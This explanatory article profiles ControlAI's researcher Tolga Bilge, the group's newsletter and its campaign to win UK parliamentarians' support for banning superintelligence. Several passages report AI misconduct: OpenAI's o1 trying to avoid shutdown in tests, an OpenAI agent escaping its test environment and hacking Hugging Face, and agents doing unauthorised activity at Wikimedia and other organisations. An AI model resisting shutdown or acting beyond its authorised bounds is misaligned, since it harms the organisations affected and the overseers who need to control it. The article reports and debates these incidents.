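# Tolga Bilge, ControlAI's newsletter and the UK campaign on superintelligence

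## Who Tolga Bilge is, and what ControlAI campaigns for

Tolga Bilge is an AI policy researcher at ControlAI, a non-profit campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas. Bilge writes regularly for the group's Substack newsletter and earlier organised an open letter calling for an international treaty on AI. ControlAI directs its campaign mainly at politicians. Since November 2024 its staff have been meeting UK parliamentarians to ask for their public support, and in September 2026 an MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill the group had drafted.

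### Bilge's public work

Bilge's Bluesky profile lists the job at ControlAI, the websites of two treaty projects and the word "Superforecaster". The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament of the 2010s, which gave the title to its most accurate participants. People still use it as an earned title. *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray*, published by Good Judgment, profiles another AI risk specialist, who qualified in the project's third season. Bilge also forecasts publicly on the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which ranks the account 130th for accuracy. A good forecasting record is a fair sign of careful judgement on questions that resolve within a few years, but it is much weaker evidence on human extinction, because nobody could ever score a forecast of extinction as correct.

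The treaty letter appeared at the end of October 2023, just before the UK hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The initiative's press release, *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (PR Newswire, 2023), described its leader, Bilge, as a British superforecaster and a master's student in mathematics at the University of Bergen. Signatories included the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Luke Muehlhauser, then a board member of the AI company Anthropic. The letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, proposed a worldwide limit on the computation for training any one model, which governments would lower as algorithms improved. It also called for a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, shared access to models of limited capability, and a commission to monitor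 compliance.

Bilge was also lead author of the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), a draft of such an agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review by Rebecca Scholefield and two co-authors, cites the draft. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the reviewers thank Bilge for advice.

In October 2024, ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan that called for a ban on superintelligence, which the 2023 letter had not done. The plan first proposes laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then an international oversight system, and finally research into powerful AI that humans can control. Bilge is counted as a co-author, but it is hard to tell how much of the plan is Bilge's work. ControlAI presents it as the organisation's own, and Miotti, the group's founder,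 lists it under Miotti's name alone.

ControlAI's *About Us* lists Bilge as "Policy Researcher" and a colleague, Leticia García Martínez, as senior policy adviser for the UK. A copy of the newsletter's front page on the Longterm Wiki shows Bilge's byline, at times jointly with Miotti. Little else about Bilge's work at ControlAI is documented. No public account places Bilge in the meetings with parliamentarians. In its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI writes that it prepared its draft bill with the help of parliamentary lawyers, but it names no individual drafter. Because the organisation is so small, a policy researcher may well have contributed to the meetings or the bill, but that is a guess.

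### ControlAI's origins, money and staff

Andrea Miotti, the chief executive, founded ControlAI in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to the group's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, its first target was "responsible scaling policies", AI companies' pledges to add safeguards as their models grow more powerful. ControlAI argued that these pledges would let the companies scale up without real limits. It credits its campaign with keeping an endorsement of them out of the summit's communiqué.

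ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments*, a submission to the US government, lists advocacy on the EU's AI Act and on deepfakes among the group's earlier work. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a strategy paper and appeal to donors from April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write that ControlAI did not focus exclusively on extinction until the end of 2024. They say the deepfakes campaign was sincere but that they would not run another like it. When a critic in an online discussion accused ControlAI's leaders of deliberately blurring extinction risk with other concerns, Miotti replied with a list of articles, speeches and testimony on extinction going back to 2023, and asked for sources.

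ControlAI has close personal ties to Conjecture, an AI company. Its chief executive, Connor Leahy (2024), recalled in *Conjecture* that the company started in a London coworking space in early 2022 and had about 20 staff two years later. In October 2024, Leahy, Miotti and Gabriel Alfour published *The Compendium*, which argues at length that advanced AI threatens extinction. Leahy has since moved to Washington, where he leads ControlAI's American work, and Alfour co-wrote the 2026 strategy paper. These personal ties do not establish that Conjecture owns or funds the campaign.

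Information on ControlAI's funding is patchy. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also signed Bilge's treaty letter, among the group's backers. The most exact figure comes from the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, 2026), where ControlAI's Washington-based entity declared donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. Essentially all of it came from one donor, Secure Future Research, with no conditions on its use. The figure covers only the US entity, so it does not show the whole group's budget. ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK, a common form for non-profits. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that may lobby.

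Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) describes a team of fewer than 15 people, including one each in Canada and Germany. The staff member in Canada had no earlier policy experience and, according to the strategy paper, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. By August 2026, ControlAI had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, according to its *Superintelligent AI*. It next aims to have a presence in every G7 country.

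### The case for prohibition

In this campaign, extinction risk means the possibility that AI beyond human control causes the death of all humans. Binding regulation means rules that legislators set in law and the state enforces, as opposed to voluntary commitments such as the scaling policies. ControlAI's definition of superintelligence varies. Its strategy documents define it as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, while its home page describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an American bill from Sanders and Casar, sets a lower threshold. It includes systems that match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to do so, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A ban based on the bill's definition would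 take effect much earlier than one that applied only to AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined.

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, and ControlAI thinks they could succeed before 2030. It argues that no method exists to contain or control such a system. Among the endorsements in ControlAI's *Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell explains that ordinary safety rules would not be enough, because developers do not understand what they are building and so could not comply with an effective rule today. The historian Yuval Noah Harari adds that a superintelligent AI would set its own goals and might deceive people to reach them. If those goals conflicted with human survival, nobody would be able to stop it.

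The campaign bases its authority on a single sentence from 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the top AI companies signed it. But the statement calls only for reducing the risk, and some of its signatories run the companies that are building the technology. The call for a halt has a different set of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported in 2025 that 50,000 people, including top AI scientists, had signed a letter asking for a moratorium on superintelligence. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that no statement since 2023 has united the top scientists with the top chief executives. The experts ControlAI cites therefore agree much more widely on the danger than on a ban.

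Miotti and colleagues argue for a ban on superintelligence because experts don't agree on any other way to avoid the danger. Some experts have elaborate ideas about how to build superintelligence safely, but none of these ideas has consensus support. Most can accept that a superintelligence nobody builds will not kill anyone. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that a ban would, at the least, significantly slow progress in general-purpose AI, and that countries would give up economic and military advantages.

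ControlAI wants specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, to remain unrestricted, so much depends on which systems the law covers. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. When readers on a discussion forum called this too onerous, its authors replied that the rule covered only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by hand. One reader pointed out that this describes nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. Another doubted that supervising large data centres could hold back progress from better algorithms. Both objections apply to almost any plan for a ban, but the second is harder to answer because a better algorithm leaves inspectors much less to find than a new data centre does.

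Experts also disagree about the size and timing of the risk. Taylor (2023) reported in *Fortune* on an open letter in which more than 1,370 technologists, executives and academics rejected the idea that "evil robot overlords" would destroy humanity. In an 80,000 Hours interview the following year, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist discussed a forecasting tournament and the stark differences in how people in such exercises view the danger from AI. Some people who take the danger seriously want a different remedy from ControlAI's. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed in July 2026 to stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade. They would also force companies to be more transparent and spread power among more firms and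 countries. Their plan is to reach superintelligence later and better prepared, whereas ControlAI leaves open whether anyone should ever build it, and Miotti regards an enforced global ban as the precondition for trying to do so safely.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan and dates it from March 2025. It has two steps, which the group sets out in ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*: design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then inform every relevant person in the democratic process and persuade each of them to take a position. That includes civil servants, ministers' offices and journalists as well as lawmakers. The policies on offer are:

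- a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence
- a ban on dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as automated AI research and hacking
- a duty on companies to show, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities
- a licensing system for advanced AI

Each country would adopt these at home, and the early adopters would then press for a treaty. Anyone may follow the plan without joining ControlAI. In a companion essay archived by the Longterm Wiki, the group dismisses existing plans as partial, secretive, slow and undemocratic.

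Miotti and colleagues accept that governments, rather than ordinary lawmakers, would have to negotiate treaties. But they argue that ministers and officials rarely take a bold position alone. These people respond to colleagues, family, the news, the legislature and voters, and tend to ignore a demand from one small faction. A campaign therefore has to reach them through many of these influences at once, including legislators, whom a small group can approach methodically. Miotti and colleagues also believe that the main obstacle is ignorance. They report that in most of their 300-odd meetings, the lawmaker had never heard anyone explain extinction risk before. They keep their message narrow because, they argue, people who vaguely dislike AI will settle for half-measures. They therefore treat any staff time spent on job losses or AI ethics as a failure.

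Much of their argument depends on the belief that this contest, unlike ordinary political ones, involves little conflict of interest, because almost nobody wants to die. That seems too optimistic. AI companies would lose a great deal under a ban, and some are already spending heavily against much milder rules. According to figures Miotti has cited, Washington lobbyists earned nearly $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and a political fund opposed to regulation, whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised more than $125 million. ControlAI estimates its chance of success at about 10% with a budget of $50 million a year and about 30% with $500 million. Miotti says these estimates already allow for growing opposition, and the strategy paper describes them as mostly gut feeling.

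### What a backbencher can do

A backbencher is an MP who holds no post in the government or on the opposition front bench. The government controls most of the Commons timetable and usually has the votes to defeat proposals it opposes, so backbenchers influence the law mostly indirectly. The easiest way is to make a public statement, whether by giving a speech, writing an article or signing a campaign statement. It has no legal force, but ministers and other MPs can see it.

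Members can also seek a debate, which obliges a minister to reply on the record. ControlAI says its work prompted two debates on superintelligence in the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, whose members can use similar procedures. An amendment goes further than a debate because it would change the text of a bill before Parliament. In 2026 ControlAI advised on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which more than ten MPs supported, would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Such amendments seldom pass if the government opposes them, though ministers sometimes concede part of the point to avoid a row.

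Finally, a backbencher can propose a new law through a private member's bill. The 20 MPs who win a yearly ballot have the best chance of success, because their bills get priority on the few Fridays that the Commons reserves for such bills. Other backbenchers can use the Ten Minute Rule, under which an MP makes a short speech for a bill and an opponent may reply at equal length. These bills rarely become law, because they get only the time left over from the ballot bills. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule for ControlAI's bill.

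## What Bilge writes in ControlAI's newsletter

ControlAI publishes a free weekly newsletter on Substack, an email newsletter platform. The newsletter had reached 167 issues by November 2026, or about one a week since the group's founding, according to *ControlAI*, its entry in Reletter's directory. Its address was controlai.news in March 2026 and blog.controlai.org by November.

On its *Projects* page, ControlAI offers subscribers a weekly roundup of AI news, updates on its own work and information on how to get involved. The last item makes the newsletter part of the campaign, because ControlAI asks people who signed up for AI news to act on it. The newsletter's front page has a permanent link to the campaign site, and ControlAI's home page has a "take action" button at the top, directly under the call to prohibit superintelligent AI.

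### Readers and authors

The newsletter had over 121,000 subscribers, according to a copy of its front page from 20 March 2026 in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI News*. This figure excludes ControlAI's wider mailing list. It probably overstates readership by a good deal, because it counts everyone who signed up, whether or not they read the newsletter. An edition published eight days earlier had 161 likes, but likes understate readership because many people read a newsletter in their email and never click anything.

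Reletter lists ControlAI's own account and six people, including Bilge, Miotti and Leahy, as authors. Bilge and Miotti jointly signed two editions in March 2026, *New Poll: People Don't Want Superintelligence* and *We're Already Losing Control of AI Agents*, which are the clearest examples of Bilge's writing for the group. ControlAI published other pieces under its own name, and there is no evidence that Bilge helped write the company watchlist, the November 2025 campaign update or the autumn 2026 editions discussed below.

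Bilge also runs a personal newsletter. Bilge (2025) promoted two pieces from it on Bluesky. In the subtitle of *Two Years of AI Politics*, from the end of 2024, Bilge wrote that despite early success, the situation had worsened and would probably get worse still. In *Stargate-gate*, from February 2025, Bilge asked whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had lied to President Trump about the money behind Stargate, a data-centre project. Bilge contrasted the announcement with Elon Musk's claim that the backers did not have the money and with reporting that they might have only $52 billion.

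### From news roundup to campaign argument

In late 2024 the newsletter was mostly a "Weekly Roundup" of three news items, some of which had little to do with extinction. The 5 December issue covered hackers' use of AI to search stolen data, a Google DeepMind weather model and the expansion of a supercomputer in Memphis. The issue a week later led with OpenAI's new model o1, which had tried to avoid shutdown in tests, then covered a Google model launch and old remarks by David Sacks, the incoming White House adviser on AI, about the dangers of AI as capable as humans.

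By 2026, most editions of ControlAI's newsletter covered a single topic under a headline that stated a conclusion. This suits a campaign better because people who read only the subject line still get the message, but it also means a misleading headline does more damage.

### "Artificial Guarantees"

ControlAI announced its list of AI companies' broken promises on 16 January 2025 and a sequel, subtitled "Judgment Day", on 14 February. Bilge reposted both announcements, neither of which names an author. The series matters to the campaign because ControlAI's case for binding regulation depends partly on showing that voluntary commitments fail.

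Each entry in ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a web version of the list, pairs something a company or its chief executive said with something they later did. The most direct entry concerns Anthropic, which, according to ControlAI, said it would not work to advance state-of-the-art capabilities, meaning the most that any existing AI can do. Anthropic then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, announcing that the model "raises the industry bar for intelligence" and outperformed competitors' models on a wide range of evaluations.

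If Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art, that promise conflicts with its later announcement that its model beat rivals on many tests. But ControlAI quotes the announcement and only paraphrases the promise, and the exact wording matters. If Anthropic had promised only to keep its research methods from rivals, it could have released the model without breaking its word. A promise to avoid speeding up the race between companies would be harder to judge, because Anthropic could argue that competitors were about to reach the same level anyway. The entry is therefore good evidence of a conflict with the promise as ControlAI words it, but weaker evidence that Anthropic broke a commitment it actually made.

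Several other entries do not involve a promise. ControlAI contrasts Altman's remark that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with a later statement that Altman's worst fear was the effect on industry. That may be a convenient change of mind, but Altman had not promised to keep the earlier view. ControlAI also reports that Anthropic called for governments to set up testing and auditing, then lobbied against the testing and auditing that California proposed. A company can want such rules in general and sincerely dislike one version of them. That explanation becomes less believable if the company opposes every version, but a single case cannot show that. Similarly, ControlAI contrasts OpenAI's explanation that being a non-profit kept it accountable to humanity with Altman telling shareholders that OpenAI was *considering* becoming a for-profit company.

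Better evidence for the general claim came later, from outside ControlAI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. These were actual commitments with conditions attached, so weakening them is more serious than most of what ControlAI had listed. The institute is hardly neutral, and its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", but anyone can check whether a company has changed its published policy.

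### Politicians and the public

On 6 November 2025 ControlAI (2025) announced an edition titled *85+ UK Politicians Support Binding AI Regulation*, promising an "important update" on the UK campaign along with other AI news. According to the subtitle, the lawmakers acknowledged the threat of extinction and called for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Readers can see from an edition like this that their side is gaining ground, and they can show it to an MP who has not yet taken a position.

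The politicians had endorsed regulation, which is less than a ban. But in September 2025 ControlAI had launched a campaign asking the public to support a prohibition on superintelligence, and on the day of the November edition it publicised Leahy's praise for a separate coalition that wanted a ban. A subscriber who followed the calls for both regulation and a ban could easily have thought that more than 85 UK politicians wanted to prohibit superintelligence.

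The same problem arises with opinion polls, which ControlAI has used since the newsletter's early months. The roundup of 19 December 2024 opened with voters' support for AI policy focused on extreme risks. On 12 March 2026 Bilge and Miotti published *New Poll: People Don't Want Superintelligence*. Neither the headline nor the subtitle included a percentage, and the subtitle was a quotation: "Artificial intelligence should serve humanity, not the reverse." Almost anyone would agree with that sentence, including the people trying to build superintelligence, so a poll showing a large majority in favour of a similar statement would reveal little about support for a ban.

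A useful question would make respondents choose between a ban, a delay until scientists can show the technology is safe, ordinary regulation and no new rules. It would also define superintelligence, since many people have never had to form a view on it. The Future of Life Institute summarised a separate American survey as showing that people want "regulation or prohibition" of superhuman AI. Combining the two answers produces a larger majority, but only people who chose prohibition support what ControlAI is asking for.

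### Losing control of AI agents

Bilge and Miotti's other March edition was about AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions on a computer with little supervision. They argued that humanity was already losing control of these agents. The subtitle, "The iceberg looms closer," reflects much of their argument, which is that today's failures are small but visible signs of a much larger danger.

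That inference needs support, because people can usually shut down an agent that does something its owner did not want and repair the damage, while ControlAI's case for a ban concerns a system that nobody could shut down. The agents' failures support that case only if they become more serious as the systems improve, or if developers cannot prevent them even when they try. Events later in 2026 made both conditions look more plausible than they had in March. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models and research tools. OpenAI then began a broad review of its models' activities, according to *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle.

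ControlAI covered the first results of that review in an edition headlined *Breaking: OpenAI's Rogue AIs Hit Over 100 Organizations*. The number was right. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September. "Hit" was a stretch, because OpenAI was still working out which incidents were only attempts and which were real intrusions, as Antipov (2026) noted in the Russian report *Больше 100 организаций под прицелом* ("More than 100 organisations in the crosshairs"). ControlAI's opening lines were more careful, describing notices about attacks "or otherwise harmful activity", which leaves room for incidents in which no agent got in.

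The next edition was *Wikipedia Hit by Rogue AI Attack*. Holt (2026) reported in *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and related sites, had linked OpenAI's agents to an outage and unauthorised activity. The activity included edits to wikis, according to Muncaster (2026) in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*. An outage and unauthorised edits are real harm, though "attack" suggests that the harm was intended.

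In the same edition ControlAI complained that, in many of these cases, the public was not learning about the incidents from the AI companies. This was at best half true, since the previous edition had been about notices that OpenAI itself sent. The complaint also fits poorly with the cases in India that ControlAI covered a few weeks later. Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India, found that none of the affected organisations had noticed the access, and that they learned of it only because the AI provider disclosed it after an internal review. ControlAI could have used these facts to make the stronger complaint that victims depend on the companies to look for such incidents and admit them.

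### The dispute over "rogue"

ControlAI used the word "rogue" in four of the five headlines it published between early October and early November 2026. Reuters, TechSpot and Infosecurity Magazine also used the word to describe the OpenAI incidents. Wikimedia put it in quotation marks ("'rogue' AI agents"), and OpenAI preferred "misaligned", the technical term for a system that acts against its developers' intentions.

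In March, a week after Bilge and Miotti's edition on agents, the AI researcher David Krueger had already used the word "rogue" without quotation marks. In *Rogue AI is already here*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Krueger (2026) applied it to present AI rather than to some future system. The word is useful because an agent that leaves its test environment and enters a stranger's computers has gone beyond anything its owner authorised. "Rogue" conveys this to an MP or a newspaper reader faster than "misaligned agent activity", the phrase with which OpenAI concedes the same point.

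Critics object that the word "rogue" suggests an AI with plans of its own. Dan Shipper, the chief executive of the media company Every, argued that the "rogue-agent angle misses the point" of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had trained the model to be unusually persistent, run it without safeguards against hacking and asked it to carry out an exploit, so Shipper was not surprised that it exploited the weaknesses it found. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar argument about the "swarms" of agents involved in OpenAI's July incident. He called the actual explanation "relatively mundane" and argued that talk of AI going rogue really refers to one very specific type of system.

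Shipper's account explains why the model was hacking, but not why it hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI meant the test to stay inside its own environment. "Rogue" fairly describes an agent that crosses that boundary, as long as readers do not take it as a claim about motive.

ControlAI has also used "rogue" for cases where it fits badly. It headlined its edition on India *Rogue AI Agents Attack Indian Organizations*, after a "Critical" advisory from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) explains that some of the agents had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests, while criminals were running the others. The criminals' agents were doing what their operators wanted. ControlAI drew this distinction in its opening lines but not in the headline. CERT-In also warned that the attackers had exploited old, well-known security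 gaps, so part of the remedy is ordinary maintenance.

The choice of word affects which policy seems justified. If the incidents are failures of containment, as Shipper's account implies, governments could require isolated tests, closer monitoring and prompt disclosure without imposing a ban. If the agents were pursuing goals of their own, ControlAI's case for prohibition would be more urgent, but the autumn incidents do not establish that they were. Whatever the agents' motives, ControlAI has the argument that a company that could not keep an agent inside a test in 2026 has given little reason to trust it with a far more capable one.

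## How ControlAI wins parliamentarians' support, and what its figures show

The newsletter is for a wide audience, but ControlAI recruits parliamentarians mainly in private meetings. The work has five steps: cold outreach, a briefing, a request to sign the campaign statement, a public statement by the parliamentarian, and action in Parliament. About three full-time advisers do this in the UK, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. By 5 May 2026, the advisers had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 parliamentarians had signed.

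### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI uses cold outreach, writing to politicians who have had no contact with the group. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its senior UK adviser, García Martínez, recalls starting with those known to be interested in AI. That was slow, so the advisers began writing to everyone else too, and more people agreed to meet than they had expected. An MP typically has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Few offices have anyone with time to study AI, so many politicians found a 45-minute explanation useful. García Martínez followed up relentlessly on unanswered emails, without annoying anybody, and tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague to see next.

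Two ControlAI staff usually give the briefing. They begin with the 2023 expert statement on extinction risk and hand over the list of signatories. Without it, advisers from a little-known group would have to prove on the spot that AI could kill everyone. Politicians who see the names of Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies tend to ask what is worrying these people. The advisers then explain that developers train AI systems on data rather than writing their abilities line by line, and cannot fully explain the result. They also bring newspaper articles and a YouGov poll run with ControlAI, in which 79% supported a UK AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

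Some politicians object that chief executives talk up the danger to attract investors. The advisers reply that scientists with no such interest share the worry, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak freely. This answers the charge of hype well, though sincere experts can still be wrong. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in these early briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks, so few could dispute what they heard. But several said that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that they were glad to hear about the risks.

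ControlAI then asks lawmakers to sign its statement. García Martínez recalls in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that when ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and staffers, they warned that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word. By May 2025 about one in three of the lawmakers it met had signed, and a year later the rate was about 48.5%, counting only those who had not backed the campaign before their meeting. Better briefings may explain some of the increase. The longer list of colleagues who had already signed probably also helped by making it less risky to sign.

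That rate applies only to people who accepted a meeting. They were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the emails, so it would be a mistake to expect half of the lawmakers who haven't had a meeting to sign. ControlAI has not published the number it approached. Miotti's impact report describes cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and if that is literally true, only about one in ten has had a meeting.

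The meetings also cannot account for all the supporters. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than 40 of the 125 supporters probably signed by email or had decided before their meeting. ControlAI's home page says lawmakers back the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you", but that part appears to be small. ControlAI's UK subscribers have sent politicians over 10,000 messages, and lgonza credits these with some 5 to 10 supporters, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Introductions from colleagues probably mattered more. García Martínez reports that once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters, they began introducing ControlAI to others.

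### How quickly the list grew

ControlAI announced on 3 November 2025 that it had more than 85 supporters. Eight days later, Lord Goldsmith became the 90th. The total passed 100 in early December and reached 125 on 5 May 2026.

Writing in early 2026, García Martínez described three phases: a slow start up to about 10 supporters, steady growth to 40 or 50, and then self-reinforcing growth, with the message "spreading faster and faster". The figures fit the first two phases, but they fit the third only for a while. If a third of the 70-odd parliamentarians briefed by mid-May 2025 had signed, the campaign had roughly 25 supporters at that point. It then gained about 65 in six months, but only 35 in the next six. In August 2026 its home page still listed the total as "125+".

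A slowdown is not surprising, since the people who were easiest to persuade had probably signed already, and in 2026 ControlAI was also working on debates and an amendment. But it is evidence against the idea that support in Parliament will keep accelerating by itself.

### Who has signed

Of the 125 supporters, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. The other 32 belong to the devolved legislatures, which make laws for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on matters such as health and education. ControlAI lists 16 in Scotland, 9 in Wales and 7 in Northern Ireland.

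The best-known supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI; Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; and the former ministers Anneliese Dodds and Sir John Whittingdale. The list also includes John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, Sir Desmond Swayne, from the right of the Conservatives, and all four MPs of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. García Martínez expected meetings to differ by party, but found that a politician's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child working in technology.

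This spread across parties makes ControlAI's coalition less vulnerable to one party's defeat. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of MPs from a single party, fell from over 130 members to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI can still lose supporters in elections. Scotland and Wales both voted on 7 May 2026, two days after the count of 125, so some of the 25 supporters there may since have left office.

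### What a supporter agrees to

The first of the campaign statement's three short paragraphs reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and chief executives have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This claim about what experts have said is true, and a politician can sign it without having a view on how likely extinction is, although it would be odd to sign if they thought the experts' concern was baseless. That probably helps explain why the staffers' warning about the word "extinction" turned out to be wrong.

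In the second paragraph, the supporters first praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services. They then make the boldest claim in the statement: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." They present this as their own view, not as a report of what others think, and they say "would" rather than "could". But the statement does not define superintelligence, and a threat to security can mean much less than everyone's death.

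In the third paragraph, the supporters say the UK can secure the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks by delivering on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made this promise in its 2024 manifesto. This makes the request easy to accept, since a Labour MP can sign without breaking with party policy and an opposition MP can sign to complain that the government has not kept its promise.

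The statement asks for binding regulation but does not ask for a ban. Compulsory testing or a licensing system that let companies continue towards superintelligence would also be binding regulation. Someone who believes the second paragraph has a good reason to oppose building superintelligence at all, but they have not said so by signing. ControlAI's campaign statement for Germany is more explicit and calls for an international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI.

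García Martínez explains the difference by the order in which the campaign proceeded. The UK statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and the advisers moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians came to understand the problem. This is not improper, since ControlAI is open about its aim, but it means that a signature is evidence of the first stage only.

### How others describe the supporters

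ControlAI's descriptions of its supporters' position vary. In May 2025 García Martínez wrote that supporters had acknowledged "the concern" that AI poses an extinction risk, which is close to the text. By November ControlAI's posts on Bluesky described them as "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI", which presents other people's warnings as the supporters' own belief. Miotti's impact report described a coalition "recognizing superintelligence as a national security threat", which is fair because the second paragraph of the text contains almost exactly this claim.

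The home page is more misleading. Like the November newsletter, it makes supporters of regulation look like supporters of a ban, by citing over 125 lawmakers' support for a campaign on "preventing extinction risk from AI" below the call for prohibition. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* does something similar. In it, members of the public demand rules "to prevent the development of dangerous AI models". Directly underneath, the page says that more than 100 UK lawmakers have supported "our statement about AI Risk", without explaining that they signed a different, milder text.

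Press reports from December 2025 mostly described the request accurately. According to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), the Guardian found that more than 100 parliamentarians had joined a coordinated call for tougher AI regulation. Hersey (2025), in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*, was more precise, reporting that they wanted the government to deliver on its commitment to legislate. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* also quoted the statement, but alongside Miotti's own call for prohibition.

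*Fortune*'s account in July 2026 was less accurate. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as such a threat. The statement contains no such request. The idea seems to come from Baroness Berger, a supporter whom Ahmed interviewed. She told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition and guardrails, along with "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. Someone can want both more British AI and no superintelligence, but Berger's answer shows that people who sign the same statement can hope for very different things.

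Better evidence on support for a ban came in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back one, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The request came from members of the two Westminster houses, so the right comparison is with the 93 supporters there, not all 125. Even if all of those making the request had also signed the statement, some 20 supporters had not joined them. Still, the numbers are close enough to suggest that many supporters were willing to go well beyond what they had first signed.

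### What share of parliamentarians?

In the Effective Altruism Forum assessment, lgonza puts ControlAI's reach at about 8.9% of "all parliamentarians" but does not give the total. If 125 people are 8.9%, the total is about 1,404 (125 ÷ 0.089). Subtracting the 650 Commons seats leaves roughly 750, about the size of the Lords, so the total seems to cover only Westminster. The 125, however, includes 32 people who do not sit there.

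If both the supporters and the total are limited to Westminster, the share is 93 of 1,404, or about 6.6%. The devolved legislatures had 279 seats at the time of the count (129 in Scotland, 90 in Northern Ireland and 60 in Wales). Including their supporters and seats raises the share to 125 of 1,683, or about 7.4%.

The assessment compares ControlAI's 8.9% with the 6.8% of local councillors who signed a pledge for the Palestine Solidarity Campaign. The correction is small, but it reduces ControlAI's lead to less than a percentage point across all the legislatures and eliminates it at Westminster.

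### The comparison with other campaigns

The assessment was mainly meant to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months is impressive. It looked at eight other British campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting, and compared how fast they had recruited supporters, how many staff they had and what advantages they started with.

| Campaign | What it counted | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
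| ControlAI | Signatures on its statement | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months |
| Zero Hour | Backing for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years |
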